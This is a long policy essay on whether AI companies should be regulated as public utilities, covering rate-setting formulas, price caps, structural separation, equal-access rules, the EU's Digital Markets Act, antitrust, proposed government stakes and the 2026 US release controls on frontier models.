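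AI has far fewer large suppliers than gas had, so the number of cases need not be a problem. The gas shortage is more relevant. When computing power is scarce, a low price ceiling alone does not create more of it. The company must ration it in some other way, such as by making customers wait, and this would only change who goes without.

### Companies that sell below cost

For OpenAI, the formula would give a much higher price than customers now pay, though people usually ask for rate regulation because they think prices are too high.

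These losses do not prove that OpenAI sells each token for less than it costs to serve, because its costs also include research, training and service for people who pay nothing. But cost-of-service regulation normally counts all of a business's reasonable costs, so the commission would have to either raise prices or rule that customers should not pay for some of these costs.

The company could ask for a lower price than the formula allows, but it probably would not do so for long. Investors accept losses now because they hope for large profits later, and they would have less reason to if a commission limited those profits to 9%. Commissions also generally refuse to let a utility recover past losses through future prices. Regulation meant to prevent monopoly pricing in 2030 could therefore end the discounts that customers receive in 2026.

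Anthropic's accounts show competition already lowering some prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. An Illinois utility must ordinarily give 45 days' notice before changing a rate, even to lower it, and cannot offer a private discount that the commission finds preferential. Those rules protect small customers from paying for large customers' discounts, but they would also have slowed some of these cuts and given rivals warning of them.

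Free users and advertising would further complicate the calculation. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). American regulators long used telephone companies' profits from Yellow Pages advertising to keep local service cheap. An AI regulator could likewise subtract advertising income from allowed revenue, but paying customers' prices would then depend partly on how many advertisements free users see.

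### Capping the price instead

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by controlling the price directly and leaving the company's profit alone. The British economist Stephen Littlechild proposed such a system in 1983, when the government was preparing to sell British Telecom. The rule limits each year's average price increase to

RPI − X

where RPI is the rise in retail prices and X is the improvement in efficiency that the regulator expects, both in per cent. British Telecom's X was 3 at first. If retail prices rose by 5%, the company could raise its regulated prices by an average of 2%.

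The cap lasts for several years. If the company cuts its costs by more than X requires, it keeps the extra profit until the next review. This gives it a reason to economise, which cost-of-service regulation mostly does not. It also gains nothing from buying unnecessary equipment. The regulator does not have to examine every expense each time a price changes, and the company can lower a price whenever it likes.

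However, choosing X is hard. The British regulator raised British Telecom's X to 4.5 in 1989, 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993 because costs fell faster than expected. An error of a few points a year is tolerable, but errors in AI could be enormous, because estimates of the yearly fall in the cost of a given ability range from about threefold to 24-fold.

Suppose a regulator starts from $2.03 and expects the cost to fall 13-fold in a year. With inflation at 3%, X would have to be about 95, and the cap after a year would be $0.16. If the cost fell only threefold, to $0.68, the cap would cover less than a quarter of the company's cost per unit. If it fell 24-fold, to about $0.08, the company could charge nearly twice its cost. These estimates measure what customers pay to reach a fixed score on a test, so the regulator would also have to use them to work out a company's own costs per token.

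A narrower cap might be more practical. The law could let a company choose the launch price of each model but forbid it to raise that price later. This would protect businesses that had built their software around a model from a sudden increase, and the regulator would not need to forecast anything. But the company could withdraw the model and offer only a more expensive one, so the law would also have to require companies to keep each model available for a minimum period. The cap would not prevent a high launch price.

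Price caps reward companies for cutting quality as well as costs, so a regulator still needs standards for the service. Governments also find it difficult to leave a company alone when it makes large profits. In 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, set limits on British distribution companies' prices. He reopened them the next year, after a takeover bid revealed how much money one of the companies could hand to its shareholders. Companies that expect this have less reason to save money.

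Evidence from American telephone companies only partly supports price caps. Alan Mathios and Robert Rogers (1989) found that AT&T charged less for long-distance calls within states that gave it flexibility over prices than in states that controlled its rate of return. Chunrong Ai and David Sappington (2002) found that local companies under caps and similar schemes modernised their networks more between 1986 and 1999, but that the schemes had little systematic effect on profits or most prices.

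Littlechild described regulation as a way of "holding the fort" until competition arrived. Several AI companies already compete, so a legislature might keep a price cap in reserve in case they stop.

### Does the formula reward too much building?

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, two economists at RAND, published the best-known criticism of cost-of-service regulation in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). They observed that a regulated company earns its profit on capital and on nothing else. Let k be what the company has to pay for capital and r the return it may earn. When the limit binds, its profit above the cost of capital is

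(r − k)B.

If r is higher than k, the company can increase this profit only by increasing B, so it has a reason to use more equipment than the job requires.

Suppose an AI company needs to handle more requests. It could pay engineers $40 million a year to make its software more efficient, or buy $200 million of chips that last five years. Raising capital costs the company 7% a year, and the commission allows it a 9% return. In the first year the chips cost the company $54 million, which is $40 million in depreciation plus $14 million for capital. The engineers are cheaper, but they add nothing to profit. The chips earn an allowed return of $18 million, $4 million more than the capital costs. So the company buys the chips, and customers pay $58 million that year instead of $40 million.

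Averch and Johnson added that a company might enter other regulated markets at a loss, because the equipment it used there would enlarge its rate base. They thought parts of AT&T's business might fit this pattern, but their paper's main contribution was theoretical.

The argument depends on r being higher than k, and on the commission accepting whatever the company buys. But a commission can refuse to pay for unneeded equipment. The delay between rate cases also discourages overspending, since the company keeps any money it saves in the meantime. Early tests on power stations gave conflicting results. Léon Courville reported in 1974 that they used too much capital, while William Boyes found no such effect in 1976.

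Stronger evidence came from states that ended cost-of-service regulation of power stations. In *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015), Steve Cicala compared coal plants that left this system with similar plants that stayed. The plants that left relied less on expensive equipment for removing sulphur and more on cleaner coal, as Averch and Johnson would have predicted. The price they paid for coal also fell by about 12%, which suggests that regulated companies had bargained less hard for a fuel whose cost they could pass on. This shows that the formula can waste operating money too.

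Under the formula, an AI company that now rents its computing power would have a strong reason to buy chips instead. Tully reports that Anthropic has already begun to do so for some data centres without regulation. If it were regulated, it would be hard to tell which purchases it made to serve customers and which it made to enlarge its rate base. Altman wants abundant capacity and might welcome the extra purchases, but customers would pay for much of any excess, whereas today investors bear the loss.

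### Does rate regulation lower prices?

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared American states with and without electricity commissions in several years between 1912 and 1937. After controlling for fuel prices, water power, income and city population, they found no significant effect on average electricity prices and no clear effect on shareholders' returns.

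They suggested that electricity companies had less monopoly power than people supposed, since a factory could generate its own electricity or move elsewhere, and that commissions were bad at controlling the monopoly power that did exist. Both explanations would apply to AI, where large customers can change suppliers and the companies understand their own costs far better than any official could.

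The comparison has weaknesses. In states without a commission, many cities controlled electricity prices, so Stigler and Friedland were partly comparing state regulation with city regulation. Companies in those states also had a reason to keep prices moderate, because high prices might have led the legislature to create a commission. And with fewer than fifty states to compare, they could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

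Gregg Jarrell's *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978) raises a harder objection to rate regulation. Jarrell found that states that adopted regulation early had lower prices and profits beforehand than states that waited, and that their prices and profits then rose relative to those of the later states. If commissions had mainly protected customers, the early states would more likely have started with higher prices and profits and seen them fall. Competition between electricity companies had kept prices low in the early states, and regulation helped to end it. A legislature that imposed rate regulation on AI while several companies were still competing could also weaken competition and raise prices, particularly if it limited entry to the market.

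### Bidding for the right to supply

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz questioned whether a natural monopoly needs a commission. He pointed out that even if only one company can sensibly supply a market, many can compete to be that company. In his example, a state invites bids to make car licence plates and gives the contract to whoever offers the lowest price. The winner has no rivals during the contract, but the bidding holds the price close to the winner's costs.

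Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 with the example of cable television in Oakland, California. The winning bidder had offered a basic service for $1.70 a month. It then fell behind on construction and its costs rose, and the city agreed to easier terms because replacing it would have been slow and expensive. Williamson concluded that a long contract for a complicated service needs so much supervision that it comes to resemble regulation.

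Later research found that the problem was real but varied in severity. Mark Zupan compared renewed cable franchises with new ones signed at about the same time, and reported in 1989 that the existing companies had not obtained much better terms. José Luis Guasch of the World Bank studied more than a thousand Latin American infrastructure contracts and found in 2004 that governments and companies had renegotiated about three-quarters of the water contracts, typically within about two years.

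In one way, AI suits Demsetz's idea better than cable did. A cable company's wires are useless outside the city they serve, so a new supplier has to buy them or lay its own. A data centre can serve other customers when a contract ends, and the next supplier can use its own. Contracts could therefore be short, perhaps a year, and the government could invite new bids as costs fell.

The government would still have to describe what it was buying. This is easy for licence plates but harder for AI, because a bidder could offer a very cheap model that passed the contract's tests and did poorly at everything else. Bidding would work best for a limited purpose, such as a basic service for schools or for households that qualify for help, where the government could name the tasks, test the answers and keep a second supplier ready. It could award such a contract without regulating the price anyone else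 pays.

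## Which parts of the AI industry would utility rules fit?

Setting the price of AI would be difficult, but price-setting is only one part of utility law. Sitaraman points out in the October essay that American lawmakers chose different rules to suit each utility industry. Many of those rules protected businesses that depended on a railway or telephone company, as well as households. A legislature could likewise look for the layer of the AI industry (chips, cloud computing, models or applications) in which a company has too much power, and apply a rule there without making the whole industry a public utility.

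Narechania and Sitaraman set out this approach in detail in 2024. They answer the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the industry's structure is stable even though its products change quickly. Applications still run on models, models on cloud computing, and cloud computing on chips. They also warn that companies would use any delay to entrench themselves economically and politically.

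### Keeping cloud companies out of other layers

Structural separation bars a company in one layer from operating in another. Narechania and Sitaraman take the Hepburn Act of 1906 as a model. Some railways also owned coal mines and could charge rival mines more or leave them short of wagons, so the Act barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a similar position, because they rent computing power to model developers and also offer models of their own. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and all three have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company therefore has a reason to favour some customers over others. According to *AI Neutrality*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to supply a model developer it had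 partnered with. If the law separated cloud computing from the layers above it, a cloud company would have no model of its own to favour.

Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than a fair-treatment rule. An official only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business, not how it treats each customer.

The railway rule was less clear than that. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, and later rulings only partly changed that. An AI law would immediately raise the same question of whether part ownership counts, because the cloud companies own stakes in model developers without controlling them. The Hepburn Act also let railways carry goods for their own use. Congress would have to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly build data centres for their own models, and whether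 they could rent out spare capacity.

Separation could also weaken competition between models. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini, and Gemini might then lose the cheap computing that helps it compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which already receive most of what businesses spend on access to models. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that chips and cloud computing may work better together, and in that case would let one company do both. This exception would let Google keep its chip business alongside its cloud business, but it wouldn't protect Gemini.

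High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* opposes a stricter version, under which cloud companies could sell only basic computing, not services built on it, and argues that this would not solve any problem. The rule would also inconvenience the many customers who now get their computing, databases and security tools from one company.

### Equal terms for businesses that compete with their supplier

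Separating models from applications would be even harder, because companies often develop the two together, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The alternative is to let a company operate in both layers but require it to treat rival applications no worse than its own.

The best-documented dispute was between Anthropic and the coding company Windsurf. In 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. *AI Neutrality* reports two explanations from Anthropic. A spokesperson said the company prioritized "sustainable partnerships" when it allocated capacity, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Any of these could have been the real reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

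OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leading staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf. In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly restricted Claude again, this time for xAI, a rival developer that was using it through Anthropic's customer Cursor, a coding tool.

*AI Neutrality* proposes barring model companies that sell to outside developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers, including their own applications, in access, price, speed or quality. A company could still offer faster service at a higher price to anyone willing to pay, and could refuse customers for reasons such as fraud or security. The paper concludes that this rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, which is probably right if the motive was to help Claude Code. But Anthropic could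 have argued that a company about to join its main rival was not similar to its other customers, and the law would need to specify whether that difference counts.

Equal prices may not be enough either. Suppose a coding application costs subscribers $100 a month. The model company spends $40 to supply the tokens an average subscriber uses, and it charges other developers $90 for the same tokens. Running the application costs another $20.

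| | Rival application | Model company's application |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $100 | $100 |
| Tokens | $90 | $40 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Profit or loss | −$10 | +$40 |

A regulator could make the model company charge its own application $90 too. The application would then lose $10 per subscriber on paper, but the company would make $50 on the tokens and still earn $40 overall. To protect the rival, the rule would also have to require the company's application to cover its costs at the token price the rival pays. The company would then have to raise the subscription to $110 or cut the token price to $80.

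A supplier can also harm a rival without changing the price, by giving it slower answers, lower limits on volume or more frequent errors (Besanson and Celani, 2026, *The Inference Bottleneck*). The rival may lose users without learning why. To detect this, a regulator could send identical requests from different accounts and compare the results, but customers' own requests vary so much that small differences would be hard to prove. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore regard equal-terms rules as second best. They add that a business may be afraid to complain about a supplier it cannot do without.

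The proposal's greatest weakness is that it covers only models a company has chosen to sell to outside developers. If selling to one developer means also selling to its competitors, the company may keep its best model for its own applications. The law could forbid that, but someone would then have to set the price, with all the difficulties of rate regulation.

### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability rules require different companies' systems to work together. Telephone companies, for example, now have to connect their networks and let customers who leave keep their numbers. The right to keep a number can lower prices even for people who stay. The economist Brian Viard found in 2007 that AT&T reduced its profit margins on toll-free services when American businesses became able to take their toll-free numbers to another carrier in 1993.

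Cloud computing has a similar problem, because customers may have to pay to move their data out and their engineers may know only one company's system. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that make it easier to switch clouds, or to train a model on one cloud and run it on another. The EU's Data Act partly does this. It has required cloud companies to help departing customers since September 2025, and will ban switching charges from January 2027.

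The two scholars suggest a common API for models, so that a developer could replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rewriting the connection. Services such as OpenRouter already provide much of this without a law. Neither these services nor a regulator could remove the need to test whether the new model does the job as well.

A more ambitious rule would require federated learning. Each company would train a copy of a shared model on its own users' data and send back only the changes, and every company would then receive the combined changes. This would stop the company with the most popular application from keeping all the benefit of its users' data. But if user data are not the main source of improvement, as Korinek and Vipra believe, the rule would do little for smaller companies, and it would give every company less reason to improve the shared model.

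### Deciding who may enter

Utility laws often require a licence to enter a market. Sitaraman (2023) gave the US Senate three justifications for this in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*. Licences can keep out unsafe or unreliable companies, prevent wasteful duplication that would discourage investment, and protect universal service from newcomers who take only the profitable customers.

Safety is the only strong reason to control entry into the AI industry today. AI companies have raised enormous sums without protection from rivals, and none has a legal duty to serve unprofitable customers. Sitaraman also suggested using licences to exclude foreign owners and to make cloud and model companies check who their customers are, as banks do. Such rules need not limit the number of companies.

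Licences can easily protect existing companies instead of the public. From 1938 to 1978, the federal board that licensed American airlines admitted no new major carriers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) included a section on entry licences in a draft of their article, but the published version has none.

### Matching the rules to the layers

| Layer | Structural separation | Equal terms | Interoperability | Entry licences |
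|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Poor fit: cloud companies' own chips compete with Nvidia's | Useful in a shortage | Useful: software written for one chip may not run well on another | Poor fit: there are too few makers already |
| Cloud computing | Strongest case, but could weaken Google's models | Good fit: computing is fairly easy to measure | Good fit: moving is expensive | Limited use: checks on customers' identity |
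| Models | Difficult: companies develop models and applications together | Good fit for sales to businesses, but hard to enforce | Partly achieved without a law | For safety only |
| Applications | Little need: many companies compete | Little need, for the same reason | Useful for moving personal data | Poor fit: would keep out small companies |

Narechania and Sitaraman would require equal terms for chip buyers only until supply improves. The rule would matter most to small buyers, who cannot design their own chips and may wait behind large customers when supplies are short.

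### Is cloud computing the real utility?

Cloud computing fits more of these rules than any other layer. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues argue in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (2025) that state utility commissions should supervise it. They point out that computing power is easy to meter and that a cloud company can offer everyone the same service, whereas a search engine adapts its results to each user. That tailoring helped Google defeat Ohio's attempt to make its search engine a common carrier.

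They also compare large cloud customers' discounts to the secret rebates of up to 50% that railways gave Standard Oil while farmers paid full price. Published prices would expose such deals. But cloud companies also give startups discounts and free credits, and a rule requiring one price for everyone would end those too. A commission could instead allow any discount that is open to all customers of the same kind.

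A duty to serve would raise fewer problems for cloud computing than for models. Nie and colleagues object to Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon supplied machines for other people's posts, while a model company that had to accept every request would produce the material itself.

But computing power is less uniform than electricity. Narechania and Sitaraman note that cloud companies increasingly offer specialised machines and software. State commissions would also struggle to supervise a company whose customers in one state use data centres in another. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) avoids that difficulty by proposing a federal law whose main parts include separation, equal terms and easier switching. According to a Vanderbilt Law School summary of the proposal, the government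 would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure to make it more resilient.

The American Prospect lists the causes of weak competition that Ramzanali identified: concentration, companies operating in several layers, advantages from their other businesses, unclear and unequal prices, and the cost of switching. His main remedies address most of these directly, but none creates another cloud company.

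Governments could also provide AI computing themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option, a government service that competes with private ones, and mention a Japanese plan for a public supercomputer open to AI companies. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and the government would own together. Both ideas look practical for researchers. Competing with Amazon would be far more expensive, since one one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion, almost three-quarters of the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to the American chip industry in 2022. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed on Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that if AI investment collapses, the government could start more cheaply by turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud.

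### The European approach

The EU already applies several of these rules to large technology companies. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main duties took effect in March 2024, covers ten kinds of digital service, including search engines, app stores, operating systems and cloud computing. It regulates only "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses need in order to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

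- it has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and operates in at least three member states;
- its service has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- the service has exceeded those user numbers in each of the last three years.

Gatekeepers must follow 22 rules. For example, they may not rank their own products above competitors' or make customers take two of their main services together. They must also let people remove pre-installed apps. De Streel (2026) concludes in *EU Big Tech Laws* that the DMA has several core features of public-utility regulation, though its drafters did not intend it to be utility regulation. Like a utility law, it sets duties in advance for a few powerful companies and requires them to treat others fairly. But no commission approves their prices, and newcomers need no licence.

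De Streel lists 23 regulated services from seven companies as of January 2026, and none is a cloud service or chatbot. The user thresholds work poorly for cloud computing because its direct customers are mostly businesses, and the people who rely on it rarely know whose machines they are using. The European Commission can still designate a company that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to do this for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and expected to take about a year.

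AI models are not one of the DMA's ten categories. To regulate a chatbot under the DMA, the Commission would have to classify it as a listed service, such as a virtual assistant or a search engine, which could lead to a dispute like the American one over broadband. The three-year condition also delays regulation of a service that grows quickly. The DMA does affect AI through services it already covers. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants access to Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies can obtain Google's search data.

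### What access rules leave out

Giving everyone access to AI on fair terms would not make the AI itself good. Cohen supports wider access to data centres and computing power, but argues that utility law mostly deals with who gets a service and on what terms. It leaves companies to decide how to build the system and what goes into it. An electricity commission can make a company connect every house without considering whether the power comes from coal or wind. Pollution limits on power plants came from environmental law, and some companies protected by utility rules have resisted cleaner energy.

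Cohen worries most about the data developers use to train AI models. Much of it comes from online platforms designed to hold people's attention and sell advertising. Cohen blames these data for models that present invented facts as true or produce antisocial answers. If every business could buy such a model on equal terms, these faults would spread further.

Cohen therefore wants developers to disclose where their data come from, and wants the law to ban some kinds of data from training, much as governments ban hazardous chemicals. The banned data would include data about what keeps users engaged, paid promotion, and posts from coordinated networks of fake accounts. Cohen would also limit how much energy and data developers use.

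Supporters of utility rules can accept much of this. Narechania and Sitaraman say that rules about market structure should complement rules about harmful conduct, and that competition might push companies to improve accuracy and privacy. Legislatures can pass both kinds of law, as they did for electricity.

Cohen's explanation of the faults is less certain than the point about utility law. Developers can change a model's behaviour considerably after its initial training, so the original data need not determine how it answers. Cohen also doubted that larger models and more data would cure these faults, and thought the attempt to reach general intelligence this way was failing. Models have become much more capable since then, so strict limits on data and computing would give up more benefits than Cohen's argument assumes, though the data may still be harmful.

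### Would competition law do better?

Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), authorities usually punish or stop a company only after it has abused its power. Supporters of this approach object that utility rules restrict companies that have done nothing wrong. Discourse Magazine notes that FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of an agency study of cloud companies because it speculated about future harm.

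There is a good case for waiting before requiring structural separation. A company that makes both a model and a coding tool can use what it learns from one to improve the other. Separation would prevent this even if no one was being harmed, whereas a court can look at the particular case. The leading model companies have also changed places several times, so a law written around today's leader might soon regulate the wrong company.

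The Windsurf dispute gives this view some support. Some users left, but the product survived. *AI Neutrality* reports that Windsurf now offers more than twenty models and that its default is based on Claude. Other startups learned to keep a second supplier. Independent companies' sales of coding products have almost tripled in the past year, even though the laboratories compete with them.

Competition authorities can also act quickly. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival AI chatbots from the business version of WhatsApp. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban during an investigation. In the United States, a government antitrust lawsuit even led to structural separation, with the break-up of AT&T.

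That lawsuit began in 1974, however, and the break-up took effect in 1984. De Streel says European competition cases also often last more than a decade. A startup that loses its main supplier within days may not survive long enough to benefit from a ruling. De Streel also says competition law deals poorly with advantages that involve no misconduct, such as the lower costs of a very large company.

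American law might not help the startup anyway. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist can usually choose not to deal with a rival. The Court left room for exceptions, such as an earlier case in which a ski company had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor. Windsurf could have compared itself to that competitor, but would first have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power. Anthropic's share of business spending on models was about 40% in 2025, and courts usually expect a share well over half.

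*AI Neutrality* also disputes that frequent changes of leader protect customers. Each new leader could exploit its position for a few months, in what the paper calls a "serial monopoly", and use the profits to strengthen its lead. This is possible, but a leader that expects to lose its position soon also has a reason to treat customers well.

Open-weight models are another source of competition. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that these models can't replace regulation, because they still depend on the same few companies for chips and cloud computing. They add that large companies can copy open products or use them to extend their own power, as Google did with Android. They also cite Linux, an open operating system that never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers. But Linux runs most of the world's cloud servers, so an open product can succeed when its customers are skilled businesses,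 as many buyers of AI models are.

A legislature can use both kinds of law. De Streel notes that in the EU, the DMA applies alongside competition law. Combining the two is harder in the United States. The judges in *Trinko* were less willing to apply antitrust law because regulators already supervised the telephone industry, even though Congress had written that the new rules left antitrust law intact. A weak law requiring equal terms for AI could therefore leave businesses with less protection than they have now, if courts treated it as a reason not to apply antitrust law.

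## Have governments moved towards utility regulation of AI?

By December 2026, no law in the United States or the EU limited what an AI company could charge or required it to serve every customer. American politicians spent much of the year on two other ideas: giving the public a share in AI companies and letting officials stop the release of dangerous models. Each has something in common with utility law, but neither would make AI companies public utilities.

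### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values the shares at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each person in the country.

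According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company that earns at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI computing, data centres or advanced robotics, so "largest" is a loose description. The president would nominate a commission of seven from a list drawn up by Congress. The commission would vote the shares and would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

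Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. The summary calls this structural separation, but the split is meant to determine which business the public gets half of. A company could still both rent out computing power and sell its own models, the combination that worries Narechania and Sitaraman.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no official cosponsors. The American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute, opposes the bill, warning in *An End to AI Competition?* that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

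### The Trump administration's talks

President Trump liked the general idea of the government owning shares in AI companies. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in early June that officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving the government shares voluntarily. Altman had first suggested this to Trump in early 2025. Trump told reporters that Americans could benefit from AI's success this way and that "they're going to like it better" (Fortune, 2026). His officials reportedly disagreed about how to use the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

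In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. The denial in that headline came from an unnamed source, and Anthropic itself declined to comment.

A stake in OpenAI would give the government a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it could also gain by delaying an Anthropic model. The Decoder adds that a stake could shield OpenAI from future regulation, and that a government with money in AI companies would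 have a reason to rescue them if they failed.

### Why owning shares is different from regulating prices

Reuters columnist Mike Dolan connected these plans to utilities in a June column, which The Sun Daily reprinted as *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026). He wrote that turning AI firms into "quasi-utilities" might no longer be a pipe dream, and asked whether people might eventually see them as state-run utilities. But the column is about ownership, and many American public utilities are privately owned.

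A government can own part of a company without regulating it as a public utility. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but no commission approves the prices of Intel's chips. By Dolan's account, the value of the government's stake rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year.

Shareholders and customers often want opposite things. Suppose the public owns half of an AI company through a fund that pays households a share of its value. If the company raises its prices so that customers pay $10 billion more a year for the same service, the fund gains $5 billion and private shareholders gain the other $5 billion, ignoring tax. A utility commission would ask whether higher costs justified the increase, while the fund would have a reason to welcome it.

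Congress would therefore struggle to combine Sanders's dividend with cost-of-service regulation. Limiting profits to a fair return on past investment would wipe out much of the shares' value, and the $7 trillion depends on that value.

The commission in Sanders's bill could still use its votes to hold prices down, but with exactly half of the votes, it could block a decision and not force one through. Its voting power might also shrink. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund had to sell 5% of its shares every year to make its payments, the fund's stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Customers would not gain any rights of their own, such as a right to service or to a hearing about an unfair charge.

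Sanders's aims are closer to utility law than his methods are. Sitaraman writes that American lawmakers' goals for utility law included limiting oligarchy as well as preventing high prices and unfair treatment. Sanders says he wants to take control of AI away from "Big Tech oligarchs".

### Nationalisation and publicly built AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders would go further than the senator, but only if the companies fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they proposed that the government take over both companies and split each in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become public utilities with local or regional owners, under strict rules that balance what customers pay against the money needed for new equipment.

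Of these ownership plans, this one contains the most utility law, because it would regulate the price of computing. It calls for nationwide distribution but does not define a duty to serve. It would also bring back the problems of rate regulation.

The authors doubted that the companies could ever make a lasting profit, since models lose their value within months and open-weight competitors are close behind. Anthropic later came close to breaking even, which weakens that argument, while OpenAI's losses support it. But if investors abandoned a company because its customers would not cover its costs, the government would take on the same shortfall and taxpayers would have to cover it.

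Public ownership can also replace regulation instead of adding to it. Some Illinois towns run their own waterworks outside the utility commission's control, and a federal AI company might similarly answer only to Congress.

A government can also build its own AI instead of regulating private companies. Schneier and Sanders report that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, and that Germany and Australia, among others, let the public run AI models on national supercomputers. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose parameters, training data and code are public.

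This approach puts no duties on private companies. It gives customers another supplier, which helps only if the public model is good enough to use. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar case for publicly owned electricity in the 1930s, calling it a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices. A public model could serve as a yardstick for everyday tasks at modest expense, but matching the best private models would cost far more.

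### The June 2026 release controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs officials to set up secret tests of advanced AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

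One clause is a little like a universal service rule. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it doesn't require any company to supply those tools.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. LBC reported Anthropic as saying that applying the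 same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

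The legal basis was doubtful. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. But the controls lasted only nineteen days, and lawsuits usually take much longer.

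OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes it as licensing in practice. These descriptions seem fair, since OpenAI had seen the government force a rival's best models offline and had good reason to agree to its request.

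In August, the government reportedly finished its framework for future releases, but the framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Safety licences and a utility's entry licence

Illinois also makes an electricity company get permission before it starts business, but for a different reason.

| | Utility's entry licence in Illinois | US release controls in June 2026 |
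|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the public need this supplier or plant? | Could this model help attackers? |
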